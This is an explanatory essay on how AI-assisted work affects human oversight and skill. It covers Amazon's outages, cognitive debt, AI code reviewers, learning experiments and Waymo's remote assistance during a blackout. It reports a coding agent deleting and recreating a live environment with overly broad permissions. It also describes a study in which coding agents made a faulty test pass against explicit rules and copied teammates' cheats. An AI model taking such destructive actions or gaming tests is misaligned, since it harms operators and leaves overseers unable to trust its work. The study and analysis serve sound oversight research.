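Two sets of outages at Amazon became the best-known examples of AI-assisted changes going wrong, although Amazon disputes much of the reporting. The first came in mid-December 2025, when Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. Customers of the cloud division Amazon Web Services (AWS) use the tool to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent act without intervention in this and another recent outage, and called both "small but entirely foreseeable".

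Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", a user error that could have happened with any tool or with manual work. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also stressed that the interruption affected a single service and that no customer asked about it. It added safeguards anyway, including mandatory peer review for access to production. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

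The two accounts are mostly compatible. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were too broad. One configuration error therefore seems to have let the agent bypass both reviewers, which is a common-cause failure. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to delete a live system.

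The outages of March 2026 were much larger and hit Amazon's shop. On 2 March the checkout showed wrong delivery times, which reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders. Amazon lost another 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours that day. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents within a week.

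Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The *Financial Times* obtained his email and a briefing for the meeting. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems or customers, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The newspaper saw two versions of the briefing and reported that somebody had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

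Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

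### What remains disputed

Amazon's statement covered incidents from about one week, whereas the pattern in the leaked briefing went back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could therefore be right that AI tools played a part in only one of the March incidents, and the briefing could be accurate about the preceding months. Amazon did not say in its statement which of the March outages involved the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a minor one or the one that lost Amazon millions of orders.

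The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Managers may have planned the rule and then dropped it, or the email may have described something narrower than the newspaper understood. Some later accounts omit the denial. For example, Wharton's business-school commentary *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon introduced additional senior reviews.

Amazon also called the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept, given its own account of events. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, mocks this claim in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. An AI tool gave bad advice, an engineer acted on it, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have, as Amazon acknowledges. Better performance by the tool, the engineer or the systems could have prevented or limited the outage. A rule that covered only AI-written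 code would not have helped, because a person made the change.

Treadwell wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. This reportedly meant a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes more fully and pass automated reliability checks while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. This approach concentrates scarce reviewing time on the systems where an error would do the most harm, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but it gives up some of the speed gained from AI.

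Amazon does not appear to have published results from the reset. Quinn doubts that the company has enough people for additional reviews, since it had recently laid off thousands. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but Roytburg reports that most of the October cuts fell on middle managers, so the total doesn't show how many experienced reviewers left. In November 2026, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company had revised its engineering guidelines to emphasize results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

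Large outages also happen without AI. In November 2026 seven organizations, including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, had major failures within five days. Woodruff (2026), a software engineer, argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that people had written, reviewed and tested all the software involved without AI. A repair Microsoft shipped in July contained its own bug, which stayed in production for more than three months until a certain kind of load made the servers lock up. Human review does not catch every bug, so an outage at a company that uses AI does not by itself show that AI made things worse.

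### Cognitive debt

The Amazon engineer who followed the outdated wiki presumably didn't know that part of the system well enough to notice the mistake. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of understanding of its own system. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in the developers' heads. Even if an AI agent writes clear code, the team may not know what the program should do, how it does it or how to change it safely.

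Storey bases this on an older idea from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is both its source code and its developers' shared theory of what it does and why they built it that way. She saw one team lose that theory in a course she taught, in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

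The example comes from a single team of students, and Storey does not say how much of the code AI had written. Evidence from companies is broader but also weak. Undo, a firm that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports the results in *AI code causes real world production outages*. By the leaders' estimates, 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. Engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Four in five leaders said their organization had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and nearly as many said releases were no faster than before AI.

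This is what one would expect if cognitive debt were building up, but there are other explanations. Debugging might take up so much of the week because AI writes more code, or because it writes worse code. Coverage of the survey gives no figure for debugging time before AI. Undo also has an interest in the answer, and it asked managers to estimate how other people spend their time. Such estimates can be far off even when people describe their own work. Anthropic cites research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

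AI-written code has apparently improved. Anthropic's staff considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better code should slow the growth of technical debt, but it has less effect on cognitive debt, because a team can fail to understand good code too and may have less reason to look at it closely.

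A proper test would follow the same teams for a year or more. Researchers could compare how long engineers take to repair faults in AI-written and human-written parts of a system, and ask the engineers to predict what a change will do before they run it. Storey lists measurement as an open question. In the meantime, she recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, though the team in the table above has no time for even this.

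AI can also help people understand a system. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to explain existing code, and some said they learned faster with it. Long-lived business software was full of undocumented connections well before AI, and an agent that can trace them may help when the colleagues who knew them left years ago. But its explanation may be wrong in a way that only someone who already understands the system would notice, as the Amazon wiki shows. Engineers also lose this help when the coding tool is unavailable.

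Cognitive debt can also be a safety debt when a company assures its customers that an engineer reviews every change. If the reviewer approves code without understanding it, the company still has a review step, but it does not work as a safeguard. The principal of this debt is the time engineers would need to relearn the system, and it grows as agents add code and as the people who remember the original design leave.

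### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic's study of its own engineers links this problem to skill. In August 2025 its researchers surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with the coding agent. Merged changes per engineer per day had risen by 67% when the engineering organization adopted the agent. Yet more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, because they still had to check the results.

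The researchers describe a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. This is close to Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, though engineers supervise continuously. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. Another said that someone who tracks down a hard bug alone reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works by doing so. Claude goes straight to the problem, so much of this learning is lost.

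A security engineer gave an example of why such learning is useful. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a very talented junior engineer might, and the engineer said that only someone with experience would have recognized the danger.

Other engineers disagreed. One admitted losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary. Another rejected the word "rusty" because it assumes that programming will one day go back to what it was. Several compared AI to earlier changes in programming. Engineers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most stopped learning how when new languages did it for them.

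The comparison only partly works. Engineers could forget about memory because the new languages handled it reliably enough that nobody had to check each result. If coding agents become that reliable, the old skills will matter as little as the agents' users expect. But as long as companies ask engineers to approve the output, the engineers need to be able to judge it. The danger is greatest when an agent is good enough that people stop practising, but its work still needs checking.

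The study did not test anyone's skill, so it does not show a decline. The survey wasn't anonymous, keen users may have been more likely to answer, and all the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. Their worries are still informative because they had little reason to criticize it. Some already practice solving problems without it. A senior engineer attributed being able to judge Claude's answers to having learned "the hard way", and said that a beginner would need deliberate effort to do the same. Shen and Tamkin have since tested this concern in an experiment.

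### Can tests and AI reviewers replace reading?

If people can't read all the code, machines could do more of the checking. By June 2026, an automated Claude reviewer at Anthropic read every proposed change before it could merge. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

A third is probably a better result than it sounds, because these bugs had already got past the existing checks and so were likely harder to find than most. The result suggests that an AI reviewer is a valuable addition to human review. It doesn't show that the AI could replace people, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught, and the AI might have missed some of those. In the example of the ten engineers, a reviewer that found a third of the remaining bugs would cut the number getting through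 from about ten a day to between six and seven. It might find more than a third, since hurried people also overlook easy bugs.

An AI reviewer can look where a person wouldn't think to. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change to the storage software TrueNAS in which the reviewer found an old bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Such reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average, so reviewing 160 changes a day would cost $2,400 to $4,000, which is probably less than the cost of 80 hours of engineers' time.

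Automated checks are most trustworthy when somebody can state exactly what the program should do and the code's author cannot influence the check. A test that compares a new sorting program with an old one on a million lists will catch errors better than any human reader. Mathematical methods can go further. Brooker (2026), an engineer and vice president at AWS, describes in *Project C2* a technique that pairs AI with automated reasoning to find rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. Because this kind of checking relies on logic, it is less likely to miss the same errors as an AI author, but it can only check properties that somebody has stated correctly.

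Errors of interpretation are harder to catch. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 working days, and an agent implements this as 30 calendar days. If the same agent writes the tests, they will also check for calendar days, and every test will pass. A second agent working from the same ambiguous instructions may well make the same mistake. In the Amazon incident, an AI reviewer that consulted the outdated wiki would have accepted the bad advice.

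Gradual release offers some protection here because it relies on what happens to users. It is good at revealing crashes and failed payments, but it does little to catch errors that easily go unnoticed, such as a wrongly refused refund or a security hole, or faults like Microsoft's that appear only under a particular load.

### Agents that copy each other's cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence on how independent AI authors, tests and reviewers are of one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated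 if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% cheated when they worked alone. But when Vaid told single agents that their code would be accepted once it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. This is a problem for companies that rely on tests instead of reading the code. A test that works well as one check among several may become less informative when agents are told that passing it is enough.

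Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so someone comparing the submissions could have mistaken them for independent solutions that agreed.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It ran on the same model as the agents but approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a reviewer evidently doesn't need to be a different model to catch cheating. However, these cheats were fairly easy to recognize because they broke an explicit rule and were visible in the code, unlike a misread requirement, which leaves no such sign.

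Cheats spread even when they were rejected. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. A reviewer this strict would presumably stop almost all of those cheats. But it would have to handle far more bad code than if the agents had worked separately, and any cheat it approved could spread to most of the team. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Warnings from honest agents also helped, though much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

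The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating happens in ordinary software work.

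They do suggest that a company should spend its engineers' limited reading time on the requirements and the hidden tests. These are usually much shorter than the code, and a mistake in them can mislead the author and every automated reviewer at once. A person who reads them closely may prevent more harm than one who skims 160 changes a day. But judging whether a test checks for the right thing takes much of the same knowledge as writing the program, so this arrangement also needs engineers who have kept their skills.

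## Experiments on learning with AI help

Engineers who learned to program before coding agents existed have a skill to preserve. People who enter a profession now may do much of their early work with AI, and it is uncertain whether they will ever gain the skill needed to check its output. Researchers have studied this mainly by letting some students or professionals use AI while learning something new, then testing everyone without it. The people who used AI learned less in some of these experiments and more in others.

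### How to tell whether someone has learned

Work that a learner does with AI reflects both the learner's ability and the tool's. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the two by defining learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without the tool at the start and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use. This includes remembering the material later and applying it to new problems. The quality of their work with the tool can rise while K₁ stays flat. Fan also cites the finding that practice often produces more durable learning when it feels harder because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes.

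In an experiment with logic puzzles, people's AI-assisted work was a misleading guide to how well they later worked alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 adults arrange six objects according to a set of clues. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two thirds of them could accept a small penalty in exchange for AI help, which revealed where one object belonged. Then everyone worked alone again. When the researchers used the middle phase to predict people's final speed, their predictions were 0.22 correct objects per minute too high for those who had used AI and 0.15 too low for the rest. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they work alone.

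A sound test needs random assignment, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In the puzzle experiment, people who had asked for AI help were slower at the end than those who had not, but some may have asked because they were struggling. The experiment randomized whether AI was available and what it cost, and comparing those groups gives weaker evidence. People offered cheap help improved by 1.32 objects per minute and people offered none improved by 1.95, but this difference could be due to chance.

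Everyone should then take the same test without AI, under supervision. It is hard to keep participants from using AI. In two pilot studies for the programming experiment described below, between a quarter and a third of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. The test should preferably come after a delay, since people can remember something for ten minutes without having learned it for good.

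### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half was allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution to both. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

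Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group scored 17% lower, but this means percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

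The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to what a reviewer of AI-written code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI got more practice debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. The extra errors often came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which was what the quiz tested.

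But the participants had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and would probably never need the library again. Someone who had to maintain the code might have used the assistant more carefully.

### Practice problems in mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

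The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor based on the same model, with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

Students with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam than students without AI. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind these percentages. Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam, so the chatbot lowered exam scores by about five points. The tutor group scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than the group without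 AI, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. The tutor therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but its users showed no measurable gain in learning, even though their practice scores were more than double those of students without AI.

Students with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

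This experiment also provides some evidence on checking, because the chatbot was unreliable. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. By their estimates, students with the chatbot scored 36 points higher than students without AI on problems it always got right, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. They did no better when the chatbot's only mistake was in the arithmetic, which they should have been able to spot, so most were apparently copying its answers.

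However, students did no worse on exam problems that matched practice problems on which the chatbot's reasoning had been wrong. This suggests that they had missed the practice of working out solutions, rather than absorbed bad methods from the chatbot.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in some computer rooms, chosen at random, could use any AI tool, and those in the other rooms could use none. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for a longer test and a second essay, again without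 help. Nobody had told them there would be more tests.

Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. This difference is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0%. Graders who did not know which group each student was in also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. The differences in the later test and the second essays both narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

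Cheating explains part of the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results are probably more trustworthy.

Both groups spent about the same time learning. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information, and 56% of them asked the chatbot to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes caution that their experiment only shows how much people learn with AI in a fixed amount of time. In ordinary coursework, students may use AI to finish sooner, and could learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

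Their result is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes compared it with 14 other experiments that gave students AI and later tested them without it. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, not the chatbots most people use. Fan cites trials with a total of 1,222 participants in which AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

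### Customer service during an outage

The best-known study from a real workplace, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained very little.

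The assistant's occasional outages were a natural test of what agents had learned. During these outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the other agents learned the best agents' methods from the assistant. A novice who reads a good reply to a difficult customer, sends it and sees that it works may well remember it for next time.

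Unlike the classroom experiments, this evidence comes from people doing their actual jobs, but it is weaker in other ways. The company introduced the assistant in stages instead of assigning it at random, and agents had more experience during an outage than before they got the tool. Researchers can allow for this by comparing them with colleagues who did not have the assistant yet, but less reliably than in a randomized trial. *Generative AI at Work* also measured how fast agents worked during an outage but did not test whether they could recognize a bad suggestion.

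Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes about technology and business, quotes a less encouraging finding from a later version of the paper. The most skilled agents followed the AI's advice more and more closely, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. They were presumably the people best able to tell that the advice was worse than their own judgement.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, likewise found that an AI assistant raised customer ratings most for the lowest-rated agents. It did not examine whether the agents learned anything, and it lists long-run learning and deskilling as topics for future research.

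### Why the results differ

The table gives the test results in standard deviations where possible, so that they are easier to compare.

| Study | What the AI supplied | Test without AI | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations, as requested | Quiz straight after the tasks | 0.74 lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Mostly answers | Exam in the same session | 0.19 lower |
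| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Exam in the same session | No clear difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly explanations, some drafting | Tests straight after and a week later | 0.28 higher, then 0.21 higher |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Real chats during outages | Faster than before the AI |

What the AI supplied clearly affected learning. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence for this, because it randomly assigned classes to the chatbot or the tutor, and both used the same model. The tutor's advantage may not transfer easily to a workplace, though, because it relied on teachers having already worked out the right answers. A firm can provide such answers for training exercises but not for new work.

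The tests also measured different things. The Turkish exam required students to solve problems, and the programming quiz asked participants to find faults in code, both of which the AI could do for them while they were learning. The Middlebury tests mostly asked for facts and concepts, and students who had AI write their essay could still read about the subject. People are more likely to fail to learn a skill when AI does the task they will later need to do themselves, and this may be the most useful distinction for predicting what will happen in a job.

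Incentives probably contributed as well. The programmers got the same fee however much they learned, and they hurried. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and gained little by finishing early. A junior employee with a deadline is more like the programmers.

Finally, people used the same AI in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the programmers who had AI into six styles of use. The twelve who asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the AI's code averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve, who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, averaged 33%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions also finished quickly, in 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for the four who delegated everything.

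The programmers chose their own style of using AI, so their results don't show that AI does no harm to people who use it thoughtfully. Those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more curious, and might have scored well above 67% without AI. The comparison is between the more diligent half of one group and everyone in the other. Each style also had only two to seven people in it. Contractor and Reyes's experiment has the same problem. Students who had AI do the work for them lost their advantage within a week, but they were only 9% of the AI users, or about six people.

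Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to be encouraged to use AI in a particular way. Contractor and Reyes found six that did this with a single AI tool. In four, including the Turkish one, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking themselves raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. Written advice on how to use AI worked in one experiment, but in another, learners pasted fewer questions into the chatbot without doing better on the exam. So the way people use AI probably affects what they learn, but an employer can't count on a page of guidelines to improve learning.

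### From a quiz to an error at work

None of these experiments tested whether people can notice an AI's mistakes in real work years after training, which is the skill most needed for oversight. Most tested people within the hour. In the puzzle experiment, the AI was always right, so participants had no mistakes to catch. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but people answering a quiz question about a fault know to look for one, while a reviewer at work usually doesn't know whether the code or report contains an error.

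The long-term effect could be smaller or larger than the short-term one. A programmer who learned little about Trio in half an hour might pick it up over the following month, or might keep delegating and never learn it. People who work with AI every day may also learn where it tends to go wrong, a skill that a test without AI does not measure. Researchers could study this by training people with and without AI, then testing a year later what share of planted errors each group catches in AI output.

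*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes a trial by Autor and colleagues that lasted longer than most. Some of the practising patent lawyers in the trial had an AI drafting assistant for three months. When they later did a task without it, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, an average score can hide a group of trainees who are falling behind.

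Yao's own study covers a longer period but is not an experiment. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT appeared improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. The study found no clear link among people who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Within that group, people who had started in the AI era and competed at university level tended to have better team results if they had shifted more towards AI-like practice.

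Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. This is plausible, but the measure is ambiguous, since programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt when they get better. (Experienced doctors, who learned their skill long before AI, are a separate case, and the evidence on whether they lose it is mixed.)

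### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

All of this assumes that novices get a job in which to learn. AI could make them more worth hiring, because it helps novices most, as in customer service. But if one novice with AI can do the work of two, or a senior employee can hand routine tasks to AI instead of a novice, a firm may need fewer novices.

Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as early signs that firms which adopt AI have been hiring fewer junior staff. This does not prove that AI is the cause, because early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. They may, for example, have recruited too many people a few years before. The beginners they turn away may also find work elsewhere. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) note that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs range from dramatic displacement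 within a few years to modest changes over a decade. They attribute this partly to the limited evidence on how labour markets absorb a new technology in its early stages.

A fall in junior hiring would take years to affect the supply of experts. A hypothetical firm has 100 experts, who each work for 25 years after qualifying, so four retire every year. It hires eight beginners a year, and half of them stay and qualify after five years of training, which keeps the number of experts stable. The firm then halves its hiring to four beginners a year because AI does much of their work.

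| Years after the cut | Experts who qualify that year | Experts at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 |
| 15 | 2 | 80 |
| 30 | 2 | 50 |

For five years the firm saves money and loses nothing, because beginners it hired earlier are still qualifying. If it notices the problem in year ten and goes back to hiring eight beginners a year, the number of experts keeps falling until year 15, stays at 80 until year 30, and returns to 100 only in year 40, once the smaller groups have retired. To recover faster, the firm would have to hire more beginners than it ever had and find enough experts to train them. The shortage is worse if beginners who learn with AI are also less likely to become competent. If the firm keeps hiring only four beginners a year and a third of them qualify instead of half, it will end up with 33 experts.

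Fifty experts might be enough if AI is reliable enough by then to need little checking. A single firm could also hire experts from its competitors, but this does not work if the whole profession has cut back on training at the same time. The firm in the example has to decide how many beginners to hire about five years before it knows how many experts it needs.

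## Robotaxis that ask people for help

A firm that trains too few experts has years to notice, but a robotaxi company can run short of people within minutes because many cars may need help from its small staff at once. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's staff, and stalled cars blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

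### How remote assistance works

Onboard software does all the steering and braking in Waymo's driverless taxis. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, according to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.

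The agent cannot drive the car, and the software decides whether to use the agent's advice. In one example from Waymo, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. An answer usually takes seconds, and in most cases the software has resolved the problem before the answer arrives. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different city.

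In this arrangement, a person helps with the cases the AI is unsure about, and the AI checks the person's answer, but that check can fail. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a human agent gave the car incorrect information.

Agents have to judge a scene they have only just been shown, like Bainbridge's operators called in after an alarm. Waymo certifies agents for each type of request and retrains them every six months, and there is no published evidence that they are losing skill. But Waymo says its software requests help less often per mile over time. If the software learns to handle the easy cases first, agents will get less practice and harder requests.

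In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. By November the fleet had grown by about half, to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer figure for agents. If it still had 70 on duty, there would be one for every 64 vehicles, though falling demand for help per mile could offset some of the difference.

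### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply.

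The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) wrote one, and San Francisco's transport agency wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights fail |
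| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo then blocks |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
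| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire crew |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The problem with the hotline was at least six months old. In June 2025, five calls to it during another emergency had brought no effective response, and the mayor had also had to contact the company himself.

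Most cars did get through. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, and blames the later delays on the surge in requests. The car at the substation was in the way well before the surge, so the backlog probably doesn't explain every incident.

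### How many cars stalled?

Waymo at first refused to disclose how often its cars had stopped, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company called the number a trade secret and that a judge reprimanded Waymo for withholding it. Waymo then released the number voluntarily.

Waymo's filing counts 1,593 stops, not cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the local fleet reportedly has only about 1,000. Only 829 of Waymo's cars were in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, so they averaged almost two stops each. A stop counts if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, so 1,593 probably overstates the number of times a car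 was stuck at a dark signal.

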